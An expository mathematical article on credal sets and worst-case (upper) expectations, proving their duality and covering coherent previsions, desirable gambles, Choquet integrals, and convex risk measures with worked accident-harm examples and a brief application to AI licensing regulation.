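# Convex sets of probability distributions and the worst-case expectations that represent them

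## What is a worst-case expectation?

A worst-case expectation is the largest expected value a quantity can have when more than one probability distribution might be correct. It is useful when people can put limits on the probabilities but cannot determine them exactly. The subject is most often called "imprecise probability", and it uses two basic objects, a set of candidate distributions and a rule that gives the largest expected value over that set.

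Ordinary probability theory begins with a state space, the set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. A probability distribution $p$ gives each outcome a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to one. If a function $f$ attaches a number to each outcome, its expectation under $p$ is the weighted sum

$$E_p[f] = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

A harm function is a function of this kind that measures damage, so larger values are worse, unlike with a payoff. If a fair coin flip causes 10 units of harm on tails and none on heads, the expected harm is 5.

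The calculation needs $p$, which is often unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect risky if its outcomes have known probabilities, and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg, and *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a version with two urns. Each urn holds 100 balls, which are black or red. The subject knows that urn A has 50 of each colour, but knows nothing about the mix in urn B. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has the chosen colour. Subjects tend to be indifferent between colours, but to prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

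No single distribution for urn B fits those preferences. The probabilities of black and red must add up to one, so at least one is a half or more, and a bet on that colour is worth at least as much as a bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the subject has too little information to form one distribution, so considers a set of them and values each bet by its smallest expected payoff over the set. If every mix is possible, a bet on urn B is worth 0 dollars. If the subject is sure that each colour makes up between 40 and 60 per cent of the balls, the bet is worth 40 dollars, which is less than the 50 dollars a bet on urn A is worth.

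Researchers disagree about whether people reason like this, but the mathematics does not depend on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its reputation suggests. It also cites a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in which subjects suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

### The credal set and its two expectations

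A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which might be the correct one. Convex means that if $p$ and $q$ belong to the set, then so does every mixture $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so on a finite state space some member attains the worst case. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that someone torn between $p$ and $q$ should keep every weighted average of them as a possible resolution of the conflict. The encyclopedia's *Historical appendix* describes his reasons for singling out averages as less than clear. Adding the mixtures never makes the worst case worse, because the expectation under a mixture lies between the expectations under the distributions being mixed.

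Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the credal set. On a finite state space its upper and lower expectations are

$$\overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p[f], \qquad \underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p[f].$$

The upper and lower expectations are functionals, meaning that each takes a whole function $f$ as input and returns one number. Much of the literature uses the terms "upper prevision" and "lower prevision" instead. The worst case is the upper expectation when $f$ is a harm function and the lower expectation when $f$ is a payoff.

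One functional is enough, because a change of sign turns either into the other:

$$\underline{E}(f) = -\overline{E}(-f).$$

Replacing $f$ by $-f$ reverses the sign of every expectation in the set, so the smallest old value, once negated, becomes the largest new one. A theorem about upper expectations therefore gives a theorem about lower ones, with the inequalities reversed. For events, the same relation means that the upper probability is one minus the lower probability that the event does not happen.

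The gap between the two expectations depends on the function as well as on the set. *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (Peng, 2010) describes a box of 100 white, black and yellow balls. The owner reveals only that there are as many white balls as black, and that there are between 20 and 25 of each. Suppose a white ball scores 1, a black ball −1 and a yellow ball 0. The expected score of a ball drawn at random is exactly 0 whatever the box contains, because white and black cancel, but the expected square of the score can range from 0.4 to 0.5.

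### Three outcomes and a bound

Suppose an operation can end safely (harm 0), in a minor accident (harm 1), or in a severe accident (harm 10). The evidence puts the probability of a minor accident between 0.1 and 0.3 and that of a severe accident between 0.01 and 0.05. The safe outcome has the remaining probability.

These limits define a credal set. With $m$ for the probability of a minor accident and $s$ for that of a severe one, the set is a rectangle in the $(m, s)$ plane, and the expected harm at any point of it is $m + 10s$. A linear expression like this reaches its extremes over a rectangle at the corners:

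| Minor | Severe | Safe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

The upper expected harm is 0.8 and the lower is 0.2. The sign rule gives the same lower value. The negated harm function takes the values 0, −1 and −10, and its largest expectation is $-0.1 - 0.1 = -0.2$. Negating this gives 0.2. With more outcomes and more constraints, there are soon too many corners to list, but as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) points out, linear programming (optimising a linear expression under linear constraints) still finds the extreme value efficiently.

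For each limit in this example, the set contains a distribution that attains it. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) calls lower probabilities with this property "coherent". Adding an upper limit of 0.95 on the probability of the safe outcome would not change the set, since the other limits already keep that probability at or below 0.89.

Suppose expected harm must be at most 1. Verifying this under uncertainty means showing that $E_p[h] \le 1$ for every $p$ in the credal set, where $h$ is the harm function. The set contains infinitely many distributions, but the bound holds for all of them exactly when the largest expectation, $\overline{E}(h)$, is at most 1. Here $\overline{E}(h)$ is 0.8, so the requirement is met. A requirement that harm stay bounded for every model in a class, such as the criterion of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency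 (ARIA), has the same form.

The guarantee covers only expected harm, so a single run may still end in a severe accident with harm 10, which the set allows to have a probability of up to 0.05. The guarantee also depends on the set containing the true distribution. If the true probability of a severe accident is 0.2, the guarantee does not apply, even though the calculation was correct.

### Why one distribution will not do

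Averaging the candidates would replace the set with a single distribution, the midpoint of the rectangle, which has $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.03$ and gives an expected harm of 0.5. The expectation under an averaged distribution is the average of the separate expectations, which can be below 1 even when some of them are above it. If the averaged distribution passes the test, it follows only that at least one distribution in the set passes.

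The difference matters if the probability of a severe accident ranges from 0.01 to 0.09, with everything else as before. The midpoint now has $s = 0.05$ and an expected harm of 0.7, so the average still meets the bound. But the upper expectation is $0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2$, which exceeds it.

Using one pessimistic distribution for every question doesn't work either, because the worst distribution depends on the question. Suppose, under the original limits, that a contract's issuer pays out 10 after a severe accident and collects 1 after a minor one. The issuer's expected loss is highest at $m = 0.1$, $s = 0.05$, where it is $-0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$. At the corner that was worst for harm, $m = 0.3$, $s = 0.05$, the expected loss is only 0.2, so any single distribution would understate either the worst-case harm or the issuer's worst-case loss.

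So the upper expectation cannot in general be the expectation of any one distribution, and it lacks the additivity that ordinary expectations have. Peng defines a sublinear expectation by four properties, and every upper expectation has them:

- If $f \ge g$ in every state, then $\overline{E}(f) \ge \overline{E}(g)$.
- A constant has itself as its value, $\overline{E}(c) = c$.
- The value of a sum is at most the sum of the values, $\overline{E}(f+g) \le \overline{E}(f) + \overline{E}(g)$.
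- Scaling by a nonnegative constant carries through, $\overline{E}(\lambda f) = \lambda \overline{E}(f)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$.

The third property reflects uncertainty about the distribution. In the three-outcome example, the upper probabilities of "safe" and "minor" are 0.89 and 0.3, which add up to 1.19, but the upper probability of "safe or minor" is only 0.99. The probability of "safe" reaches 0.89 only if minor accidents are as rare as the limits permit, while 0.3 is the probability of "minor" when they are as common as possible, so no distribution gives both. Bounding two sources of harm separately and adding the results therefore gives a valid bound on the total, though perhaps a loose one. The sum is exact when one of the harms is constant. For example, an extra harm of 0.2 in every state would raise the upper expected harm from 0.8 to exactly 1.

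For the lower expectation the inequality is reversed, and the functional is superlinear. If the share of each colour in urn B lies between 40 and 60 per cent, half a bet on black has a lower expectation of 20 dollars, and so does half a bet on red. Together, the two half-bets pay 50 dollars for certain, which is more than the 40 dollars their separate lower expectations add up to. Gilboa and Schmeidler include this gain from hedging in their theory as an axiom, "uncertainty aversion".

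Recording only the upper and lower probability of each event discards information. Suppose the two accident probabilities rise and fall together, so that the possible distributions lie on the straight line from $m = 0.1$, $s = 0.01$ to $m = 0.3$, $s = 0.05$. Every event has the same upper and lower probability on this line as on the whole rectangle, but the issuer's upper expected loss on the contract is 0.4 on the rectangle and 0.2 on the line. This is Peng's technical reason for taking expectations rather than probabilities as the basic notion.

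### Six routes to the same functional

People have doubted exact probabilities since at least 1921, when John Maynard Keynes argued that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. The statistician and codebreaker I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can be specified only to within an interval. The worst-case functional itself developed in at least six fields.

In imprecise probability, Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed a full statistical theory from upper and lower previsions, which he read as selling and buying prices for gambles. In robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate errors in the assumed distribution, Peter Huber used the same functional in 1981 and called it the "upper expectation". In decision theory, Gilboa and Schmeidler found the conditions under which a person's preferences amount to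 maximising the smallest expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions. In finance, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four desirable properties for a risk measure, and the measures that have them are maximum expected losses over a set of distributions. In program semantics, which gives programs a mathematical meaning, Carroll Morgan and Annabelle McIver reached the lower expectation by asking what average payoff a program guarantees when some of its steps are random and an adversary decides others. In stochastic calculus, Peng started from the sublinear expectation and rebuilt the law of large numbers, the central limit theorem and Brownian motion on it.

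Peng credits Huber with the first proof, for finite state spaces, that such a functional is always the upper expectation of some set of distributions, and says that Artzner and his co-authors rediscovered the theorem independently. Gilboa and Schmeidler knew of earlier work by Smith, by Wald, and by Huber and Strassen, and wrote that their central idea was not new. The fields also use different sign conventions. In finance, a position $X$ is a payoff, so its risk is $\rho(X) = \overline{E}(-X)$, the upper expectation of the loss.

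Walley's approach also differs from classical robust statistics in interpretation, because it does not assume that a true distribution exists (*Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, 2008). For a robust statistician, the 0.8 in the example is an upper bound on the true expected harm, provided the true distribution lies in the set. For Walley, it is the lowest payment for which a cautious person would agree to bear the harm. The calculation is the same under both interpretations, but only the first makes the bound a claim about the operation itself.

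With only four corners to check, one can work with either the credal set or its upper expectation. But if the operation is repeated ten times and the probabilities can change within their limits each time, there are $4^{10}$, more than a million, ways to choose one corner per repetition. The upper expectation avoids the need to list these choices if it can be applied one step at a time. On a finite state space, replacing the set with its upper expectation loses no information, because each determines the other. Infinite spaces, loops, adversarial choices and new evidence each complicate this replacement, so the question is when one can compute with the upper expectation alone.

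## Why do a closed convex set and its upper expectation determine each other?

On a finite state space, the correspondence is geometric. With $n$ outcomes, a function $f$ and a distribution $p$ are both lists of $n$ numbers, and the expectation of $f$ under $p$ is their dot product $p\cdot f$. Peng defines a sublinear expectation by four axioms, which require the functional $\overline{E}$ to be monotone, constant-preserving, subadditive and positively homogeneous.

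To get from a credal set to a functional, take maxima: $\overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}}p\cdot f$. To get back, collect every distribution that respects the functional's bounds:

$$\mathcal{M}(\overline{E})=\{p : p\cdot f\le\overline{E}(f)\ \text{for every } f\}.$$

The theorem is that these two operations undo each other for any non-empty credal set and any functional that satisfies the four axioms. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) state both directions together as a "coherence theorem", a name that comes from the betting interpretation described below.

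### Starting from the set

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a non-empty credal set. The maximum $\overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}} p\cdot f$ exists because $\mathcal{M}$ is closed and bounded and $p\cdot f$ varies continuously with $p$. It also satisfies the axioms. If $f\ge g$, then $p\cdot f\ge p\cdot g$ for every $p$ because the weights are nonnegative, so $\overline{E}(f)\ge\overline{E}(g)$. A constant $c$ has expectation $c$ under every $p$ because the weights add up to one, so $\overline{E}(c)=c$. Multiplying $f$ by $\lambda\ge 0$ multiplies every expectation by $\lambda$, so $\overline{E}(\lambda f)=\lambda\overline{E}(f)$. For subadditivity, let $p\in\mathcal{M}$ maximize the expectation of $f+g$. Then $\overline{E}(f+g)=p\cdot f+p\cdot g\le\overline{E}(f)+\overline{E}(g)$.

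It remains to recover $\mathcal{M}$ from $\overline{E}$. Every $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $p\cdot f\le\overline{E}(f)$ for all $f$, by the definition of a maximum, so $\mathcal{M}(\overline{E})$ contains $\mathcal{M}$. To show that it contains no other distributions, take any distribution $q$ outside $\mathcal{M}$, let $p^*$ be the point of $\mathcal{M}$ nearest to $q$, and set $f=q-p^*$. No $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$ can have $p\cdot f>p^*\cdot f$, because a small step from $p^*$ towards such a $p$ would stay in $\mathcal{M}$ and come closer to $q$. So $\overline{E}(f)=p^*\cdot f$. But $q\cdot f$ exceeds $p^*\cdot f$ by the squared distance between $q$ and $p^*$, so $q$ violates the inequality for $f$ and is not in $\mathcal{M}(\overline{E})$.

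The points where $p\cdot f$ equals $\overline{E}(f)$ form a separating hyperplane, a flat surface with $\mathcal{M}$ on one side and $q$ on the other. The proof uses closedness to ensure that the nearest point exists and convexity to ensure that the small step stays inside the set. If the original set is not closed or not convex, $\mathcal{M}(\overline{E})$ is its closed convex hull, the smallest credal set that contains it.

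One can draw the argument when there are three outcomes. *Imprecise probability foundations*, a set of teaching slides (Quaeghebeur, 2026), represents distributions over win, draw and lose as the points of a triangle, and each value of an expectation as a line across it. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the distributions with expected score −1/2 form the line from $(1/4,0,3/4)$ to $(0,1/2,1/2)$. Raising the value slides the line parallel to itself, and the upper expectation is the last value at which the line still touches the credal set. Each function's upper expectation therefore rules out the points beyond one line, and the credal set is what remains after every function has been considered.

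### Starting from the functional

Now suppose that we know only $\overline{E}$, and that it satisfies the axioms. The set $\mathcal{M}(\overline{E})$ is closed and convex, because each $f$ imposes one linear inequality on $p$. To show that it is also nonempty and large enough to attain the value $\overline{E}(f)$, we need to find, for each $f$, a distribution $p$ in $\mathcal{M}(\overline{E})$ with $p\cdot f=\overline{E}(f)$. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives such a $p$, because it extends a linear function from a small space to a larger one while keeping it below a sublinear bound.

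Fix a non-zero $f$ and define $L$ on its multiples by $L(tf)=t\,\overline{E}(f)$. For $t\ge 0$ this equals $\overline{E}(tf)$. For negative $t$ it is at most $\overline{E}(tf)$, because $0=\overline{E}(f-f)\le\overline{E}(f)+\overline{E}(-f)$. So $L$ is linear on the line spanned by $f$ and never exceeds $\overline{E}$ there.

Next, add one new direction at a time. Suppose that $L$ lies below $\overline{E}$ on a linear space $V$, and let $g$ be a function outside $V$. Giving $L(g)$ the value $c$ keeps $L$ below $\overline{E}$ on the larger space exactly when

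$$L(w)-\overline{E}(w-g)\ \le\ c\ \le\ \overline{E}(v+g)-L(v)\quad\text{for all } v,w\in V.$$

Such a $c$ exists if no lower limit exceeds any upper limit, and subadditivity guarantees this:

$$L(v)+L(w)=L(v+w)\le\overline{E}(v+w)\le\overline{E}(v+g)+\overline{E}(w-g).$$

After $n-1$ steps, $L$ is defined on every function. Let $p(x)=L(1_x)$, where $1_x$ equals 1 at $x$ and 0 elsewhere. These weights are nonnegative because monotonicity gives $-p(x)=L(-1_x)\le\overline{E}(-1_x)\le 0$. Their sum is $L(1)$, which equals 1 because preservation of constants gives $L(1)\le 1$ and $-L(1)=L(-1)\le -1$. So $p$ is a distribution in $\mathcal{M}(\overline{E})$, and the expectation of $f$ under $p$ is $\overline{E}(f)$.

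Subadditivity and positive homogeneity alone make the functional a maximum of linear ones, and the other two axioms ensure that those linear functionals correspond to probabilities. Hu and Peng (2009), in *On the Representation Theorem of G-Expectations and Paths of G–Brownian Motion*, state the result in this form for functions on any state space, where the linear functionals need not be countably additive. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) points out that in finite dimensions, Minkowski's theorem on separating hyperplanes can replace Hahn–Banach.

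### Both directions on the accident example

In the three-outcome example, the probability $m$ of a minor accident lay between 0.1 and 0.3 and the probability $s$ of a severe one between 0.01 and 0.05. Let $f$ take the values $a$, $b$ and $c$ on safe, minor and severe. Its expectation is $a+m(b-a)+s(c-a)$. Since $m$ and $s$ vary independently, one can maximise the two products separately, and the result is

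$$\overline{E}(f)=0.77a+0.2b+0.03c+0.1\,|b-a|+0.02\,|c-a|.$$

The first three terms are the expectation under the midpoint distribution, and the absolute-value terms are the amount added for uncertainty. For the harm function $(0,1,10)$, the midpoint expectation is 0.5 and the added amount is 0.3, which sum to the earlier figure of 0.8.

Conversely, this formula alone determines the rectangle. Requiring $p\cdot f\le\overline{E}(f)$ for $f=(0,1,0)$ gives $m\le 0.2+0.1=0.3$, and requiring it for $f=(0,-1,0)$ gives $-m\le -0.2+0.1$, so $m\ge 0.1$. Similarly, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$ give $s\le 0.05$ and $s\ge 0.01$. These four bounds define the rectangle. Other functions add no further constraints, because $|m-0.2|\le 0.1$ and $|s-0.03|\le 0.02$ already imply $p\cdot f\le\overline{E}(f)$ for every $f$.

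The Hahn–Banach step does not always determine $L$ uniquely. For $(0,0,10)$, which counts only severe accidents, the value of $L$ on $(0,1,0)$ can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Each value gives a different worst distribution, and all of them have $s=0.05$. For the full harm function, $L$ is unique because only one corner of the rectangle attains 0.8.

That corner, $m=0.3$ and $s=0.05$, is worst for every function with $b\ge a$ and $c\ge a$, meaning every harm function where neither kind of accident is better than a safe outcome. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* studies such collections of functions that share an extreme distribution, called normal cones. Within one cone the upper expectation is linear, here $0.65a+0.3b+0.05c$. So if injuries and property damage are both at least as bad in either kind of accident as without one, the worst case for their total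 is exactly the sum of their separate worst cases.

### A dictionary of operations

A closed convex set and its upper expectation determine each other, so every operation on credal sets has a counterpart on upper expectations. Here $\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}$ denotes the upper expectation of $\mathcal{M}$, and $0\le\lambda\le 1$.

| Credal sets | Upper expectations |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{M}\subseteq\mathcal{N}$ | $\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}(f)\le\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}(f)$ for every $f$ |
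| Convex hull of $\mathcal{M}\cup\mathcal{N}$ | $\max\{\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}(f),\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}(f)\}$ |
| Mixture $\lambda\mathcal{M}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{N}$ | $\lambda\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}(f)+(1-\lambda)\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}(f)$ |
| Image of $\mathcal{M}$ under a map $T$ | $\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}(g\circ T)$ |
| $\mathcal{M}\cap\mathcal{N}$, if non-empty | $\inf_g\{\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}(g)+\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}(f-g)\}$ |

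If $\mathcal{M}\subseteq\mathcal{N}$, then $\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\le\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}$ everywhere, because a maximum over a larger set is at least as large. Replacing an awkward credal set with a larger, simpler one therefore still gives a valid bound. Conversely, if $\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\le\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}$ everywhere, each $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies all the inequalities that define $\mathcal{N}$, so $p$ belongs to $\mathcal{N}$. The upper expectation of a union of two credal sets is the larger of their upper expectations for each function, and adding mixtures of their members does not raise it. If two teams defend different credal sets, this larger value gives a bound that holds for both.

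The mixture consists of all $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$ with $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$ and $q$ in $\mathcal{N}$. Since $p$ and $q$ vary independently, the maximum expectation over the mixture is the weighted sum of the maxima over $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$. A standard case in robust statistics is contamination, where an analyst gives weight 0.95 to one distribution and allows any distribution for the remaining 0.05. The upper expectation over all distributions is the largest value of $f$. With the midpoint distribution of the accident example, the worst-case harm is therefore $0.95\times 0.5+0.05\times 10=0.975$, just under the limit of 1.

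For images, suppose $T$ merges minor and severe into the single outcome "accident", which has probability $m+s$. We can find the upper expectation of a function $g$ on the merged outcomes without working out the new credal set, by applying the old formula to the function $g\circ T$ on the original outcomes. If $g$ is 1 on "accident" and 0 on "safe", then $g\circ T$ is $(0,1,1)$, and the formula gives an upper probability of 0.35 for an accident.

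Intersections are the only hard case. The smaller of the two upper expectations is a valid bound on $\mathcal{M}\cap\mathcal{N}$, but usually a loose one. Suppose one study gives only the limits on $m$ and another only the limits on $s$. Under the first study's limits alone, the worst case for the harm function is $m=0.1$ and $s=0.9$, with expected harm 9.1. Under the second's alone, it is $m=0.95$ and $s=0.05$, with expected harm 1.45. Both values exceed the limit of 1. We can get a tighter bound by splitting the harm function into $(0,1,0)+(0,0,10)$, then using the first study to bound $(0,1,0)$ and the second to bound $(0,0,10)$. These bounds are 0.3 and 0.5, and their sum, 0.8, is the exact upper expectation on the intersection.

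To see why the best split is always exact, let $F(f)$ be the infimum. If a distribution $p$ is in both sets, then $p\cdot f=p\cdot g+p\cdot(f-g)\le\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}(g)+\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}(f-g)$ for every $g$, so $p\cdot f\le F(f)$. $F$ inherits the four axioms, so by the theorem it is the upper expectation of $\mathcal{M}(F)$. Taking $g=f$ and then $g=0$ shows that $F$ is at most each of the two upper expectations. Hence every member of $\mathcal{M}(F)$ belongs to both sets, and $\mathcal{M}(F)$ is their intersection.

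If $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ do not meet, a hyperplane separates them, so some $g$ has $\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}(g)+\overline{E}_{\mathcal{N}}(-g)<0$. Scaling $g$ up drives the infimum to minus infinity, so contradictory evidence produces an absurd value.

### Why bounds on events are not enough

In the accident example, the line and the rectangle give every event the same upper probability but give the contract's issuer different worst-case expected losses, so the upper probabilities of events do not determine an upper expectation. For a single distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes determine every expectation because expectations are additive.

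Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of distributions on three states whose coordinates all lie between $1/6$ and $1/2$. It is a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of $1/6$, $1/3$ and $1/2$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the triangle whose corners are every other corner of the hexagon, $(1/6,1/3,1/2)$, $(1/3,1/2,1/6)$ and $(1/2,1/6,1/3)$. In both sets, each single state has lower probability $1/6$ and upper probability $1/2$. An event of two states is the complement of a single state, so its probability ranges from $1/2$ to $5/6$ in both. Every event therefore has the same lower and upper probabilities in both sets.

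The function $f=(1,0,2)$ has different upper expectations on the hexagon and the triangle. On the hexagon, its expectation is largest at $(1/3,1/6,1/2)$, where it is $1/3+1=4/3$. The triangle lacks that corner, and the expectations at its own corners are 7/6, 2/3 and 7/6, so its upper expectation is 7/6. If $f$ measures harm and the limit is 1.25, the triangle meets the limit, but the event bounds alone cannot establish this. They can only overestimate the worst-case expected harm, because the set of all distributions that respect them contains the true credal set.

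The Choquet integral is a standard way to turn event bounds into a bound on an expectation. It adds up the probabilities that $f$ reaches each successive level. For $f=(1,0,2)$, the upper probability is 5/6 for reaching level 1 and 1/2 for reaching level 2, so the integral is 4/3. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) proves that the Choquet integral of a lower probability never exceeds the lower expectation. By a change of sign, the integral of an upper probability never falls below the upper expectation. The paper also states that the integral equals the expectation if the lower probability $\underline{P}$ is 2-monotone, meaning that $\underline{P}(A\cup B)+\underline{P}(A\cap B)\ge\underline{P}(A)+\underline{P}(B)$. The hexagon and the triangle have the same 2-monotone lower probability, but the integral is exact only for the hexagon. So the equality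 also requires the credal set to contain every distribution that the event bounds allow.

### Prices, sure loss and coherence

Walley reached the same theorem without assuming any distribution. His theory, as Miranda sets it out in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, starts from a person's willingness to trade gambles. A gamble is a bounded function that gives a reward, in units of utility, in each state. The lower prevision $\underline{P}(f)$ is the supremum of the prices at which the person will buy $f$, and the upper prevision $\overline{P}(f)$ is the infimum of the prices at which the person will sell it. Selling $f$ for $\mu$ is the same transaction as buying $-f$ for $-\mu$, so $\overline{P}(f) = -\underline{P}(-f)$.

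The person need not price every gamble. But two requirements apply to any list of buying prices. It avoids sure loss if no combination of purchases loses money in every state. It is coherent if, in addition, no combination of purchases shows that the person should be willing to pay more for some gamble than its listed price. Both are contained in the condition

$$\sup_x\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[f_i(x)-\underline{P}(f_i)\big]-j\big[f_0(x)-\underline{P}(f_0)\big]\Big)\ge 0$$

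for all gambles $f_0,\dots,f_k$ on the list, repeats allowed, and all whole numbers $k,j\ge 0$. The case $j=0$ is avoidance of sure loss.

In Miranda's example, a contestant named Jack draws a ball from an urn and can buy two prizes that depend on its colour. In thousands of euros, the first pays 10 for green, 5 for red and 0 for black, and the second pays 0, 5 and 9. If Jack pays 5 for the first prize and 5.5 for the second, he spends 10.5 and wins at most 10, which is a sure loss. No probabilities for the three colours give the prizes expectations of at least 5 and 5.5, because together the prizes never pay more than 10. In general, prices lead to a sure loss exactly when the set of distributions whose expectations are at least those prices is empty.

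Next Jack offers 5 for the first prize and 4 for the second, and asks at least 6 to sell the second. These prices no longer guarantee him a loss, but they are inconsistent. Buying the first prize for 5 changes his wealth by 5, 0 or −5, depending on the colour. Selling the second for 5 would change it by 5, 0 or −4, which is never worse. Since he accepts the purchase, he should also accept the sale, so his asking price of 6 is too high.

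The credal set gives the same correction. The two buying prices require $10g+5r\ge 5$ and $5r+9b\ge 4$, where $g$, $r$ and $b$ are the probabilities of green, red and black. These inequalities define a region with corners $(0,1,0)$, $(1/5,4/5,0)$, $(5/9,0,4/9)$ and $(1/2,0,1/2)$. The largest expectation of the second prize over this region is 5, at the all-red corner, so no distribution compatible with the buying prices gives it an expectation as high as the selling price of 6.

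This is the lower envelope theorem. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) states it for an arbitrary collection of gambles: the prices are coherent exactly when each is the smallest expectation of its gamble over the set of distributions under which every gamble's expectation is at least its price. When the person has priced all gambles, coherence reduces to three axioms. For upper previsions these are subadditivity, positive homogeneity and $\overline{E}(f)\le\max f$. Terán shows in *Sublinear expectations* that, on bounded functions, the three are equivalent to Peng's four. The bound $\overline{E}(f)\le\max f$ follows from Peng's axioms by comparing $f$ with the constant $\max f$. Conversely, the three axioms imply monotonicity, because if $f\le g$, then $f-g$ is never positive, and so $\overline{E}(f)\le\overline{E}(g)+\overline{E}(f-g)\le\overline{E}(g)$. Terán remarks that Peng cites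 Walley but seems not to have known that the two definitions coincide.

Coherent prices also have consequences for gambles that are not on the list. Suppose Jack is offered a third prize, which pays 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for black. Buying it for 2.8 changes his wealth by −0.8, 0.2 or 1.2. Buying a fifth of the second prize at his accepted price changes it by −0.8, 0.2 or 1. Buying the third prize is never worse, so he should be willing to pay 2.8 for it. He is not committed to paying more, because the third prize has an expectation of exactly 2.8 at the corner $(1/5,4/5,0)$. Prices found this way are the most cautious coherent prices compatible with the original list, and Walley calls them the natural extension. Linear programming uses the same pairing to certify bounds on harm, with a combination of bets proving that the price is at least 2.8 and a distribution proving that it is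 at most 2.8 in this example.

### Desirable gambles

Prices are themselves a summary of something simpler, the set of gambles that a person would accept at no charge. Miranda calls a gamble almost-desirable if the person would accept it after the addition of any positive amount, however small. Under a lower expectation $\underline{E}$ these gambles form the set

$$\mathcal{D}=\{f:\underline{E}(f)\ge 0\}.$$

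The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains every nonnegative gamble and no gamble that is negative by at least a fixed amount in every state. It is a closed convex cone, so sums and positive multiples of its members stay inside it. Every set with these properties comes from exactly one credal set, which consists of the distributions under which each member of $\mathcal{D}$ has a nonnegative expectation. The price of $f$ is the largest $\mu$ for which $f-\mu$ is in $\mathcal{D}$. A harm function $h$ satisfies $\overline{E}(h)\le 1$ exactly when $1-h$ belongs to $\mathcal{D}$, which means that a cautious person would be almost willing to bear the harm for a payment of 1.

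The duality between gambles and distributions has a recent application in AI regulation. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator who cannot inspect a provider's AI model and sees only random evidence from tests. Each provider pays an entry fee $C$ and picks a licence from a menu. A licence is a function that sets the provider's earnings for each possible test result. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to expect earnings of at most $C$ from any licence on the menu, and every compliant provider to expect more than $C$ from at least one. Such a menu exists exactly when the evidence distributions of non-compliant providers form a credal set.

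Each half of the proof gives one direction of the correspondence. A condition of the form "expected earnings at most $C$ under every licence" is a list of linear inequalities, so it can only define a closed convex set. Conversely, if the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates it from any given compliant distribution. After rescaling, the separating function is a licence that is profitable for that compliant provider and for no non-compliant one. The paper notes that this is awkward for checklists, because a provider that fails any one item is non-compliant, so the non-compliant set is a union, and unions of convex sets are seldom convex. The result also assumes that providers care only about expected earnings, which seems a strong assumption for a firm that can enter the market just once.

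### Dropping positive homogeneity

Positive homogeneity makes twice the harm exactly twice as bad. In finance this is often wrong. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, give the example of an investor who has to sell a large holding at once and gets a lower price per share than for a small one. Föllmer and Schied, among others, therefore replaced subadditivity and positive homogeneity by the weaker requirement of convexity,

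$$\overline{E}(\lambda f+(1-\lambda)g)\le\lambda\overline{E}(f)+(1-\lambda)\overline{E}(g)\quad\text{for } 0\le\lambda\le 1,$$

while keeping monotonicity and the rule $\overline{E}(f+c)=\overline{E}(f)+c$. The risk measure $\rho(X)=\overline{E}(-X)$ is then called convex.

A credal set can no longer represent such a functional, since every maximum of expectations is positively homogeneous. What takes its place is a penalty $\alpha(p)$ on each distribution:

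$$\overline{E}(f)=\max_p\{p\cdot f-\alpha(p)\},\qquad \alpha(p)=\sup_f\{p\cdot f-\overline{E}(f)\}.$$

Pelessoni and Vicig also require $\overline{E}(0)=0$, which makes the smallest penalty zero. Without this condition, a person could put a nonzero price on a gamble that always pays zero, and might even accept a sure loss.

The credal set is the special case in which every penalty $\alpha(p)=\sup_f\,(p\cdot f-\overline{E}(f))$ is zero or infinite. This happens when $\overline{E}$ is positively homogeneous. If $p\cdot f$ exceeds $\overline{E}(f)$ for some $f$, multiplying $f$ by a large number makes the excess as large as one likes, so $\alpha(p)=\infty$. If there is no such $f$, the supremum is zero, reached at $f=0$. Without homogeneity, a penalty can also be positive and finite, which means the distribution is treated as implausible but not impossible.

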